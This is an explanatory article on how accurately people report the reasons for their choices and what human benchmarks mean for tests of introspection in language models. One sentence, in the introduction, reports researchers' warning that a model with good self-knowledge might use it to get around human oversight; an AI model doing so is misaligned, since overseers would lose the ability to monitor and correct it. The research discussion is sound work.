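# Differences between people in introspective accuracy, and what they mean for testing AI introspection

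## What is introspective accuracy, and which human should a machine be compared with?

Introspection is how people learn about their own minds from the inside, including what they are thinking or feeling, why they just chose one thing over another, and how sure they are of an answer. Some people report these things far more accurately than others. In the last few years, researchers have asked language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, similar questions and compared the results with human scores. How well a model compares depends a good deal on which people were tested.

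One test of introspective accuracy has versions for both people and machines. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to make a hundred choices, each between two homes to rent. The homes differed on nine attributes, including size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, participants rated how much each attribute had counted in their choices, which is its attribute weight. The researchers then used mathematical models to infer the weights that best explained each person's choices, and correlated these with the weights the person had reported. That correlation is the person's weight accuracy. A score of 1 means the reported pattern matches the inferred one, 0 means the two are unrelated, and a negative score means the person had it partly backwards. The average in the first study was 0.80, and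 individual scores ranged from near perfect to worse than chance.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested introspective accuracy in GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model. They trained it on the choices of a hundred invented shoppers. One was Macbeth, who was looking for a condo. His choices depended on five weights that the researchers had drawn at random and never showed to the model, so he was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. GPT-4o then chose between new condos on his behalf and, in separate conversations, stated how heavily it was weighing each feature. Across all the shoppers, the weights it stated correlated at 0.54 with those inferred from its choices. The correlation was only 0.10 for a copy of GPT-4o without the training, so common sense about what shoppers want does not explain the match.

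A model can choose consistently without accurately reporting how it chooses. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the exercise with another model and a set of characters that included Gregor Samsa choosing a washing machine. Partway through training, the model's choices already followed the hidden weights closely (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports bore little relation to its choices (0.25). Later in training, the correlation between reports and choices rose to 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

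A language model is a neural network, in effect a huge set of adjustable numbers, trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Further training teaches it to answer questions and carry out tasks. Its developers can read every number and still not know why it gave a particular answer. Asking the model would be an easy way to find out, but *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) cites several studies in which models gave plausible explanations that missed what drove their decisions. Plunkett and colleagues hope that better self-reports would show engineers when bias or bad information lies behind an output, and might even reveal a dangerous motive. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues add that introspection could help with questions of moral status, because if models could introspect, people could learn something by asking a model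 whether it was suffering. They also warn that a model with good self-knowledge might use it to get around human oversight.

### Introspection, accuracy and ground truth

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) sets three minimum conditions for a judgment to count as introspective. It must be about one's mental states or processes, not the outside world. It must come from a method that works only on one's own mind. And it must be about the present or the very recent past. Someone who sees an angry face in the mirror and concludes "I'm angry" has not introspected, because the same method would work on anybody else's face. Philosophers disagree about what else to require, such as whether introspection must detect a state that was already there or take deliberate effort, but these three conditions are enough for most purposes.

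Such a route gives privileged access, meaning information about oneself that an equally informed outsider lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives hunger as an example. Other people have to infer your hunger from your face, your body or what you tell them, but you don't.

Introspective accuracy is how closely a self-report matches an independent measure of the state or process reported, called the ground truth. In the homes study the ground truth was itself an estimate, and a person who describes a decision perfectly can still get a poor score if the researcher has fitted the wrong model to it. A good estimate took some care, because across the studies only 40% of participants weighed everything up in the way textbooks describe. The rest took shortcuts, such as going by a single attribute. Studies in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone followed the textbook, and Morris and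 colleagues think that those studies probably misjudged how much people knew about their own choices as a result.

There is no agreed definition of introspection for AI, and a model could meet one proposed definition and fail another on the same data. Binder and colleagues count a fact as introspective if a model reports it correctly and a stronger model, given the first one's training data, does not. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, require a process that is more reliable, though not necessarily perfectly so, than anything an outsider could do with the same amount of computation or less. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, requires that the report be accurate and depend causally on the state it describes, without that dependence running through text the model has already written.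 The model must also internally represent the state as its own, rather than just put the state into words. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, also think privileged access is not enough, because a model uses its internal states even to judge whether a film review is favourable, and nobody calls that introspection.

### Four things a self-report can be about

Ground truth is most practical to establish for the reasons behind a choice. Researchers can use a long series of decisions to infer how much weight a person gives each factor, as in the homes study, or they can change one detail for half of the participants and see whether the two groups' judgments differ.

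Momentary experience is at the other extreme. If a woman says that she was picturing her kitchen when the phone rang, nobody can check. An interviewer can question her carefully and look for contradictions, but has nothing independent to score her report against. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the best-known sceptical paper on self-report, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) accepted that people know their current sensations and what they are attending to, but doubted their reports about mental processes. With a language model, experimenters have an option that they lack with people. Lindsey planted the internal pattern for a concept in a model and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought, so the experimenter knew the right answer in advance. Lindsey leaves open whether a planted pattern has anything to do with experience.

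Feelings show in the face, body and behaviour, but these signs can disagree with what people report, and then it is unclear which to believe. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1969 experiment in which people took painful electric shocks and then agreed to a second round. Those with a flimsy reason for agreeing showed a much weaker skin response to the shocks and learned the accompanying task faster than those with a good reason, but they did not report significantly less pain. Perhaps the shocks hurt them less and they failed to notice. Or perhaps skin response is a poor measure of pain and their reports were accurate.

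Whether an answer is right has the clearest ground truth, an answer key, but the key contains facts about the world rather than about the person or model answering. Plunkett and colleagues point out that a model with well-judged confidence can tell its good answers from its bad ones, but it may do so by inference from the answers themselves, without knowing how it produced them. Similarly, a student may judge her confidence well because she has learned that she usually gets questions about dates wrong.

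So a high score on one of the four is not evidence of a high score on another, and a human benchmark for one cannot be used for the others.

### Being right without looking inward

People can also be right about their own minds without introspecting, by inferring from their behaviour or from general knowledge. Morris and colleagues compare hearing a song in your head with noticing that you are humming and concluding that a song must be in your head. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, imagine someone who has read a popular book on mental shortcuts and correctly guesses that they used one. Explanations like these look exactly like self-knowledge when they happen to identify the real cause of the behaviour, and psychologists call them confabulation when they are sincere but miss it.

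Nisbett and Wilson report an experiment which shows that an accurate self-report may not be evidence of introspection. Women read a long file on a job applicant and rated her intelligence, among other things. The researchers had varied five details of the file between readers, including her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers then said how much each detail had affected their rating. For intelligence, their reports correlated at 0.94 with the true effects. But a second group, who never saw the file and only said how such details would affect them, gave answers that correlated at 0.98, since it is common knowledge that good grades make a person seem clever. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's.

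This kind of comparison is an observer control, in which an outsider, human or model, answers the same questions about the subject. Morris and colleagues gave their observers more information. Each observer saw all hundred choices of one participant and earned a bonus for describing that person's weights correctly. The participants had no bonus and still did better than the observers, by 0.17 on average for homes and 0.25 in a version with films. Binder and colleagues asked models about their own hypothetical answers, such as whether the answer to a prompt would be odd or even. After Llama 70B, a model from Meta, and GPT-4o, a more capable model, were trained on the same examples of Llama's behaviour, Llama was right about its own answers 48.5% of the time and GPT-4o was right about Llama's 31.8% of the time.

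By contrast, Song and colleagues asked models whether their "temperature", a setting that controls how random the output is, was high or low. The models judged their own setting no better than other models did. Song and colleagues compare this to a patient who reports a fever after reading a thermometer that someone else used on him. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the evidence for privileged access in models as mixed.

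An observer control can't fully settle whether subjects introspected, whichever result it gives. When observers do as well as subjects, the subjects may still have looked inward and reached an answer that was also easy to guess. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objected that Nisbett and Wilson had inferred too much from the similarity. When subjects do better, they may have used private information that didn't come from introspection. For example, a Manhattanite might know that people like her give up space for location. Morris and colleagues checked for this and found that observers demographically close to their chooser did no better than other observers. This is some evidence against that explanation, but it can't exclude theories peculiar to one person. For comparisons between models, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) warn in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their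 Knowledge of Language* that an advantage in self-prediction could reflect other differences between the two systems.

Morris and Plunkett raise another problem, which applies to the Macbeth experiment. Training a model to make certain choices may, as a side effect, teach it the matching description. Its report would then be correct without depending on the process it describes, and could stay the same even if that process changed. Plunkett and colleagues accept this. They measured the accuracy of GPT-4o's reports and do not claim that it introspected.

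### Which human?

A model's score on a fair test of introspection can be compared with at least four standards. The first is the ideal introspector, an imagined subject whose self-reports are always complete and correct. No such person exists. The *Introspection* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that no major contemporary philosopher thinks the whole mind is open to introspection, and early visual processing is a standard example of what is not. The second standard is the human mean. The third is the top scorers in some sample. The fourth is the human distribution, the full spread of scores in a described sample, which gives the model a rank instead of a pass or a fail.

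An invented example shows how far these can diverge. Two groups of ten people take a weight-accuracy test, and each group has a mean score of 0.60. In the "even" group, everyone scores between 0.56 and 0.64. In the "split" group, five people score between 0.20 and 0.30 and five between 0.90 and 1.00. A model scores 0.70.

| Standard | Model against the even group | Model against the split group |
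|---|---|---|
| Ideal introspector (1.00) | Below | Below |
| Human mean (0.60) | Above | Above |
| Best person | Above (0.64) | Below (1.00) |
| Human distribution | Above 10 of 10 | Above 5 of 10 |

The model is better than the average human in both columns. In the first, it is more accurate than every person. In the second, it falls in a wide gap, where no person scores, between people who barely know their own weights and people who know them almost exactly.

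The choice of human score already matters in published comparisons. After extra training in self-report, the models in the Macbeth experiment reached a correlation of about 0.75. Plunkett and colleagues judged this similar to people, citing 0.80 as the highest correlation anyone had observed in humans. But 0.80 was the mean of the first homes study. Many of its best participants scored close to 1.0, and a second run with new pairs of homes had a mean of 0.86. About half of the people in those two studies had based their choices on a single attribute, so they could get a perfect score just by naming it, whereas the models had to report five weights for every shopper. Each person's score is also imprecise because it is based on only nine attributes. Some of the difference between the best and worst participants must therefore be measurement error, which also affects a model's rank among them.

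## How well do people know the reasons for their choices?

Morris and colleagues described the homes study to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average weight accuracy. Their average guess was 0.44, but the true figure was 0.80. Only three guessed that high, and none guessed higher. Senior faculty were the furthest off, with an average guess of 0.32. This pessimism probably owes much to Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 paper, especially its experiment with stockings.

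### The stockings and the detergent

Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position. When the interviewer then asked directly whether position might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it. The researchers suspected that shoppers like to see everything before they choose, which would favour whatever they see last.

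In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later answered questions such as naming a detergent. Some pairs were chosen to steer the answers. For example, a student who had learned "ocean-moon" was more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such pairs, the share of students who gave the expected answer doubled from 10% to 20% because of the steering. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but hardly any gave a pair as a reason for their answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box. When the researchers asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably had an effect. Even these students may have been guessing, since for some answers nobody reported an influence, and for others more than twice as many students reported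 one as the researchers estimated had actually been influenced.

The researchers then described the experiment to outsiders, who judged how likely each word pair was to prompt each answer. The outsiders' judgments correlated positively with what the students had said about themselves, and both correlated slightly negatively with the pairs' real effects. These similar mistakes suggest that the students and outsiders were drawing on the same source.

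Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their choices using shared theories about why people do things. Someone who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the people there may have asked herself why people in general enjoy parties, and then checked only that her worst enemies weren't there. Her answer will be right if the general theory fits her case. On this view, some people could still explain their choices more accurately than others, but only because they choose for more ordinary reasons.

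The experiment with the job applicant's file fits this account. Readers and outsiders were about equally good at saying what had affected ratings of her intelligence, a judgment for which common knowledge is a reliable guide. But the readers' reports about their other ratings were close to useless, correlating with the true effects at −0.31 for how much they liked her, 0.14 for how sympathetic she would be and 0.11 for how flexible she would be. The outsiders did no better or worse on these ratings, and their answers correlated with the readers' at between 0.77 and 0.89.

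A much older experiment by Norman Maier, which Nisbett and Wilson describe, suggests that even people who name the right cause may be guessing. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. Most got stuck. Maier then casually set one cord moving, and typically within 45 seconds they had tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. After persistent questioning, slightly less than a third credited the moving cord. But Maier had first shown some people a weight twirling on a cord, a hint he had found didn't help. Everyone who saw both hints credited the useless one and denied that the moving cord had played any part.

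### What the critics objected to

In a 1978 reply, Smith and Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their position in a way no evidence could refute, had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and had used the wrong statistical tests. They reanalysed the job-applicant experiment and found clear evidence that the readers did have access to their own reasons. The original correlations also rest on only five points each, because they compare average reports with average effects across five details of the file. A correlation of 0.14 from five points is compatible with almost any true correlation.

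Their most important objection, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) summarise it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, is that the evidence compared individual reports with effects measured across groups, so it cannot establish what any particular person could or could not access. In the detergent experiment, suppose that 100 students learn "ocean-moon" and 20 of them then say "Tide". Going by the average effect, about 10 would have said it anyway. A student who says "my mother uses Tide" may be one of those 10, and therefore right, but nobody can tell. If all 20 deny that the word pair influenced them, the experimenters know that some are wrong but not which ones, so they cannot score individuals or say whether some people know their own reasons better than others do.

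In *Self-reports on mental processes*, Nihm sets out the disputed inference, which is that if people fail to identify the variable an experimenter changed, they do not understand the causes of their own behaviour. But someone can know most of what influenced her behaviour and still miss the one factor the experimenter picked. Nisbett and Wilson conceded part of this, accepting that participants may often have been right that something else mattered more, and that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also said that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Their own predictions of what would influence the participants were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

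*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a more recent criticism, arguing that sceptics about introspection have confused the causes of a mental process with the process itself. A shopper might report accurately that she felt each pair of stockings and that the last one seemed softest, without knowing that it seemed softest because it came last. The psychologists Ericsson and Simon, whose work Šekrst and Geld also discuss, similarly distinguished reporting what you attended to during a task from explaining why you reached a decision, which takes further inference. This defence of introspection concedes a lot, because the shopper still cannot say what caused her preference, which is usually what people want to know when they ask for a reason.

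Nisbett and Wilson found one body of research in which people were partly accurate about their own judgments. Clinical psychologists diagnosed patients from test scores and stockbrokers assessed stocks, and both groups then said how heavily they had weighed each piece of information. The weights they stated were at least somewhat related to the weights researchers inferred from their judgments. Nisbett and Wilson attributed this to training, since professionals learn rules about what should count. They suggested testing this by asking a stockbroker what weights he thinks another broker uses, then checking whether the weights he gives for himself predict his own judgments any better than those do.

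These studies followed each person through a long series of judgments, so researchers could score individuals. They can also do this in experiments where they secretly switch what someone chose. Morris and colleagues revived the older approach of following each person through many judgments, with better models of how people choose and with outside observers as the check.

### A hundred choices by one person

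Morris and colleagues ran three studies of people's own choices, each with 300 participants, about 240 of whom remained after exclusions. Two studies used imaginary homes and the third used real films, described by attributes such as the quality of the plot, dialogue and cinematography. So that the film choices had some consequence, participants had to watch the trailer of a film they had picked. Everyone made ten practice choices and then a hundred real ones, and had to wait seven seconds before each. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it later.

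The textbook model of such a choice gives each option a value:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Here x is the option's value on an attribute, scaled from 0 to 1, and w is the attribute's weight, from −1 to 1. If homes range from 1,000 to 3,000 square feet, a 2,000-square-foot home has an x of 0.5 for size. Under the model, the person prefers the option with the higher V. Fitting the model means finding the weights that best account for all hundred choices.

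People can simplify this sum in three ways. They can consider only one attribute. They can weigh several attributes equally. Or they can register only which option is better on each attribute, so that a home of 2,000 square feet beats one of 1,600 by as much as it would beat one of 1,000. People can use these shortcuts alone, together or not at all, which gives six possible methods. The researchers worked out which method best explained each person's choices. They first tried the procedure on simulated choosers whose weights and methods they knew, and it recovered both.

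Afterwards, participants read a plain description of each shortcut, answered comprehension questions about it, and rated how well it described what they had done. They reported their weights in three formats, because someone who has looked only at size may not think in graded weights. They rated each attribute on a 100-point scale, ticked the ones they had cared about, and picked the one that had mattered most. They also said which way each attribute had counted, for instance whether they preferred more of it or less.

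An example with two invented people, Ana and Ben, shows how to turn this into a score. It uses five attributes instead of nine to keep the sums short. Ana and Ben made exactly the same choices, so they have the same fitted weights, but they describe themselves differently.

| Attribute | Fitted weight (both) | Ana's report | Ben's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Kitchen | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
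| Quiet street | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Garden | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Parking | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The formula for the correlation, with r for reported weights, f for fitted weights, and r̄ and f̄ for their averages, is:

weight accuracy = Σ(r − r̄)(f − f̄) / √[Σ(r − r̄)² × Σ(f − f̄)²]

For Ana, the top of the fraction is 0.32 and the bottom is about 0.35, so her weight accuracy is 0.92. For Ben, the bottom is the same but the top is only 0.06, so his weight accuracy is 0.17. He thinks he wanted a quiet street, but he was choosing by size.

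Ana's ratings are on average 0.1 too high, but this doesn't lower her correlation, which doesn't depend on how high the ratings are overall. The researchers therefore also calculated the average size of the gap between reported and fitted weights, which is 0.14 for Ana and 0.30 for Ben. Their real participants averaged 0.13 and 0.12 in the two studies about homes and 0.21 for films.

### How accurate people were

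The main results of Morris and colleagues were as follows.

| | Homes, first study | Homes, second study | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean weight accuracy | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Share who used a single attribute | About half | About half | 15% |
| Mean weight accuracy without them | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Share who reported the full method correctly (chance: 17%) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

People who chose by a single attribute raise the mean, because they only had to name that attribute to score a perfect 1. Most did, though naming a wrong one would have scored −0.125. They made up about half of the first sample, so the means in the table imply that they averaged roughly 0.85.

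Leaving them out lowers the means by only about 0.05. The remaining participants might still have scored well because they knew which attributes they had ignored, which is easier than knowing how much they cared about the rest. To check this, the researchers dropped every attribute to which a person had given a weight near zero, and the means hardly changed. When they kept only each person's three most heavily weighted attributes, the means were 0.71 and 0.80 for homes and 0.42 for films. So most people who used several attributes had a fair idea of their relative importance, though a better one for homes than for films.

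Participants knew less about their method. People who had used a particular shortcut were about twice as likely to report it as people who had not. But in every study, more than half of the participants were wrong about at least one of the three shortcuts. Here the decision scientists' pessimism was justified. They predicted that 36% of participants would be right about all three, almost exactly the actual figure for homes.

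### Why outsiders did worse this time

In the study by Morris and colleagues, observers averaged only about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, even though they had seen every choice. For homes, the choosers' reports explained twice as much of the variation in fitted weights as the observers' reports did, and for films they explained five times as much. Choosers were also 24% to 35% more likely than observers to report the full method correctly, although the statistical evidence for that difference is weaker.

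This seems to directly contradict Nisbett and Wilson, whose outsiders did as well as the participants. Two differences between the experiments explain much of the conflict. One is that the homes study listed and labelled every factor that could matter and then asked about those factors, whereas nobody labelled the position of the stockings. People may be good at judging the importance of things they know they considered, but bad at noticing influences that never occurred to them. Morris and colleagues warn that factors may be harder to report when they are less explicit than in a table.

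The other difference is that the readers of the job application were judging a stranger, which people who share a culture tend to do in similar ways. How much Ana cares about kitchens is particular to her. Nisbett and Wilson had always accepted that people know their own likes and dislikes better than outsiders do. Their defenders could therefore say that the participants were only reporting preferences they already knew about, such as a strong dislike of small homes.

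Morris and colleagues think that people's prior beliefs about themselves are unlikely to fully explain their accuracy. If people were relying on such beliefs, those with more experience of choosing homes or films should have been more accurate, but they were not. The results for method are also harder to explain this way, since few people can have had a prior opinion on whether they compare homes by how much bigger one is or simply by which is bigger. Accuracy about method was well above chance, but much further from perfect than accuracy about weights. The researchers propose a more decisive test using subtle visual cues, which can change how people weigh attributes in ways that nobody would predict about themselves. If people could report the change, prior beliefs would be a poor explanation.

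### Knowing how you differ from other people

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, used far fewer choices and a different statistic. Their participants made 14 choices, each among three homes described by six attributes, and then divided 100 percentage points among the attributes to show how much each had influenced their choices. To infer weights from so few choices, the researchers borrowed a method from marketing that uses the whole sample's answers to improve the estimate for each person. For each attribute, they then correlated the stated and inferred weights across participants. The six correlations averaged 0.54.

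The correlation of 0.54 and the 0.80 reported by Morris and colleagues measure different things, so the lower number is not a failure to reproduce the higher one. Suppose everyone gives a lot of weight to the mortgage and very little to the size of the plot, and says so. They would all have good weight accuracy, the measure used in the homes study. But a correlation across people is high only if those who say they care about the mortgage more than others do really do care more. If everyone in a sample just described what most people want in a home, each could get a good weight accuracy, but the correlation across them would be about zero. A correlation of 0.54 is therefore harder to explain by shared theories.

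In a second study, Cash and Oppenheimer had 825 people choose between homes, jobs, colleges or romantic partners. The participants' average correlations were between 0.48 and 0.51 in all four domains. To find out how high the correlation could go, the researchers also simulated participants who chose strictly by the weights that the real ones had stated. These simulated participants had perfect self-knowledge by design, but averaged only 0.59 to 0.65, because 14 choices are too few to estimate the weights exactly. Simulated participants who chose at random averaged about zero.

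The gap was wider when the researchers studied school choices. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) had participants choose between high schools that differed in graduation rates, test results and other attributes. Their averages ranged from 0.45 to 0.54, compared with 0.69 to 0.79 for simulated participants with perfect self-knowledge. Parents of teenagers did no better than a mixed sample of parents and non-parents. The weights that participants stated would have led them to a different school in 16% to 21% of the choices, depending on the sample.

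The researchers concluded that participants did not know how much weight they had placed on the attributes. That conclusion is too harsh, since participants got about two-thirds of the way to the ceiling. The ceiling is also a little high, because the simulated parents apply their priorities with perfect consistency. A real parent who knew her priorities perfectly but applied them unevenly would fall short of it.

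### Why do some people score higher than others?

To explain why scores ranged from perfect to worse than chance, Morris and colleagues began with three mundane explanations: some methods of choosing are easier to describe, the models fitted some people better, and some participants understood the questions better. Together, these differences accounted for 3.5% of the variance in weight accuracy in the first homes study, 21% in the second and 27% with films. For accuracy about shortcuts, the figures were 17%, 19% and 2.3%. At least 73% of the variance was therefore unexplained in every case.

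The participants also completed many other measures, including questionnaires about self-reflection and insight, tests of attention and reasoning, and questions about their experience with such choices. None of these predicted accuracy after correction for the number of comparisons, and none had a strong or consistent relationship with it even without the correction. People who considered themselves insightful were apparently no better than anyone else at saying how they had chosen. Demographics were also poor predictors in Cash and Oppenheimer's school studies. People with higher incomes were more accurate in one sample, and people with college degrees were more accurate in another, but neither result was consistent across the studies.

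Morris and colleagues suggest that some people may pay more attention than others to their own thinking while they choose, but they also say that the leftover variation could just be noise or differences in effort. Noise is a serious possibility because, with so few attributes, one answer can change a person's score a lot. If Ben had rated size at 0.9 instead of 0.3, and changed nothing else, his weight accuracy would have been 0.80 instead of 0.17. A single answer has less effect when there are nine attributes, but it still has some.

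The standard formula for the uncertainty of a correlation gives a rough estimate of how much a person's score could vary by chance. With nine attributes, a person whose true weight accuracy is 0.80 would score between 0.29 and 0.96 on 95% of tests. If the true figure is 0.57, the average for films, the range is −0.15 to 0.90. If everyone in a sample had that true accuracy, about 6% would still score below zero. These ranges are only a guide, because the formula treats the nine attributes as a random sample from a much larger set, which they are not, but they are nearly as wide as the spread between people that needs explaining.

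Noise would also make it harder to find anything that predicts accuracy. If only 35% of the variance in weight accuracy reflects stable differences, a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.80, and the true correlation between the two traits is 0.30, a researcher could expect to see a correlation of 0.30 × √(0.35 × 0.80), or about 0.16. A correlation that small could easily lose statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. The questionnaires' failure to predict accuracy is therefore good evidence against a strong link, but not against a modest one.

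The direct way to separate stable differences from noise is to test the same people twice. Morris and colleagues recommend this but did not do it. Cash and Oppenheimer tested 239 people who returned after a day or two and chose between new sets of homes. Each person's score was the distance between their stated and inferred weights, after a transformation that accounts for percentages having to add up to 100. Lower scores indicate greater accuracy. The average was 0.34 in the first session and 0.36 in the second, so practice did not help. In their later study, simulated random choosers averaged 0.42 to 0.46, and simulated participants with perfect self-knowledge averaged 0.27 to 0.33.

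People's scores in the two sessions correlated at 0.59. Interpreted as test-retest reliability, this means a little under 60% of the variance in scores was stable over a day or two. The correlation is below the usual standard of 0.70 but well above what pure noise would produce.

Some of the stability in people's scores may not reflect self-knowledge. The transformation uses logarithms, which exaggerate differences between very small percentages. Someone who habitually answers "0%" for anything she hardly considered could score poorly in both sessions, however well she knew her own priorities. The inferred weights were less stable than the scores, with an average correlation of 0.47 between sessions, so a consistent style of answering may account for some of the 0.59 correlation between scores.

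A third study by Cash and Oppenheimer gives some reason to think that the scores measure more than response style. In it, 220 people chose between pop songs based on descriptions of features such as tempo and length, then listened to three real songs that matched one of the choices. People whose stated weights were closer to their inferred weights tended to be happier with what they had chosen. A habit of answering "0%" would not obviously help people choose songs they like, though the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

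## Do people and language models notice when their choice is switched?

In the detergent experiment, nobody could tell which students were wrong about their own reasons. Psychologists at Lund University in Sweden found a way to identify individuals who gave reasons that could not be right. They secretly handed people the option they had just rejected and asked why they had chosen it. The psychologists call failing to notice the switch "choice blindness".

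### The card trick

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. Some participants had two seconds to look, some had five, and some had unlimited time. After a participant pointed to a face, the experimenter laid both photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table. On some trials, the participant then picked it up and explained the choice while looking at it. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter had hidden a copy of the other face behind the chosen photograph and slid that copy across instead.

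Participants showed signs of noticing 46 of the 354 switches at the time, or 13%. An interviewer later asked them increasingly pointed questions, explained the trick, and let anyone who thought they had noticed it pick out the switched faces. Even on a generous count that included these later detections, participants caught no more than 26% of the switches. Those with unlimited time did better, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. Of the people who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would have noticed if someone had switched the faces.

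Some of their explanations could only be about the wrong photograph, as when someone who had chosen a blonde woman said it was for her dark hair. Others could only be about the original choice, as when someone holding a photograph of a solemn woman praised her smile. Many would have fitted either face. Raters who did not know which choices had been switched found the explanations of switched and unswitched choices equally emotional, detailed and confident. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, collected explanations from another 80 people, encouraging some to talk for up to a minute. A statistical comparison of the wording again found very few differences between the two kinds of explanation.

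The 2005 paper raises the possibility that ordinary explanations are confabulated too. Similar wording is weak evidence for this, because people looking at a face will talk about its eyes and hair whether or not they chose it. The experiment also has no ground truth for why anyone preferred a face, so it can expose some false explanations but cannot measure how accurate people's explanations usually are. The homes study could measure this, and most people did well, though the attributes were labelled for them. The card trick shows that people can explain a choice they never made as fluently and confidently as one they did make, so a confident explanation is not necessarily accurate.

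### Who catches the switch?

Detection depends heavily on the task. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2018) describes earlier work in which eyewitnesses who had picked someone from a line-up missed 71% to 82% of switches to a different face. Witnesses who had said the culprit was not in the line-up missed only 12% to 18% of the cases in which the researchers claimed they had picked someone. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents reported about 10% of switches at the time, while children choosing between toys reported more than half. The two groups did different tasks, so this is not evidence that children are more observant.

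In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) tested each of 60 students on three switches of neutral faces and three of sad ones. The students caught about 34% of the neutral switches and 18% of the sad ones. Eight students caught all three neutral switches, but only one caught all three sad ones, so at least seven of those eight missed a sad one. A student's score therefore depended partly on which faces she saw.

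The researchers also published how many students caught none, one, two or all three switches. The table compares their counts for neutral faces with the counts expected if all the students were equally good at catching switches. In the third column, every student has a 34% chance of catching each switch. In the fourth, every student has a 23% chance until they catch one and a 69% chance after that, because catching one makes them suspicious.

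| Neutral switches caught | Actual students | Everyone at 34% | Everyone at 23%, then 69% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 17 | 27 |
| One | 13 | 27 | 13 |
| Two | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| All three | 8 | 2 | 7 |

The counts alone are not good evidence that some students are consistently better than others at noticing switches. They don't fit the assumption that every student had the same constant chance of noticing each switch, because too many students caught none or all. But identical students who became suspicious after their first catch would produce almost the same counts. This close fit does not establish that the students were identical, because the two percentages in the last column were chosen to match the data.

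Individual scores are even less informative. Someone with a 63% chance of catching any given switch would miss all three about 5% of the time. With only two switches, someone with a 78% chance would miss both about as often. A score of zero can therefore be consistent with anything from never noticing a switch to noticing most of them.

Using more switches per person helps, but it also gives people more chances to become suspicious. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) switched 32 people's choices five times each in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*. Twenty people reported none of the switches at the time, and only one reported all five. The best predictor of catching a switch was how many the person had already caught. Either growing suspicion or a stable talent for noticing switches would explain this. Gender and measures of thinking style did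 not predict who caught more, but the scores were so imprecise that the researchers could easily have missed a modest link.

### Noticing and saying nothing

People may also notice a switch and keep quiet, because nobody has asked them to look out for mistakes and speaking up can mean accusing the experimenter of one. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this possibility with 41 people who chose between colour photographs on a computer. Each person saw eight switches, and together they reported 56% of them at the time. The researchers then revealed the trick and showed everyone a sheet with all the pairs. Participants picked out 83% of the switches they had not mentioned, and on average wrongly picked fewer than one unswitched pair each. Their pupils had also widened when switched photographs appeared, including on trials where they did not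 report the switch.

Ten people had reported no switches at the time, 23 had reported some and eight had reported all of them. But the ten who had reported none later picked out an average of 6.7 of their eight switches, about as many as everyone else. Nine of the ten said they had thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment. Ranking people by the number of switches they reported would therefore have measured their willingness to speak up much more than their knowledge of what they had chosen.

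People may identify a switch afterwards without having noticed it at the time, because they can compare the photograph they remember liking with the one they had to explain. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, provide some evidence that people retain this kind of information. They asked 88 people to rate faces on a ten-point scale and then changed three of each person's ratings by three points. Participants objected to 40.5% of the changes. When later asked for their original ratings, they gave them exactly for 43% of the changes they had missed and 52% of those they had caught, a difference that could be due to chance. They gave the altered rating less than 3% of the time. Some may have rated the faces afresh, but they had clearly not adopted the false ratings. By contrast, Johansson, Hall and Sikström (2008),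 in *From Change Blindness to Choice Blindness*, report that people often remembered the switched choice as theirs.

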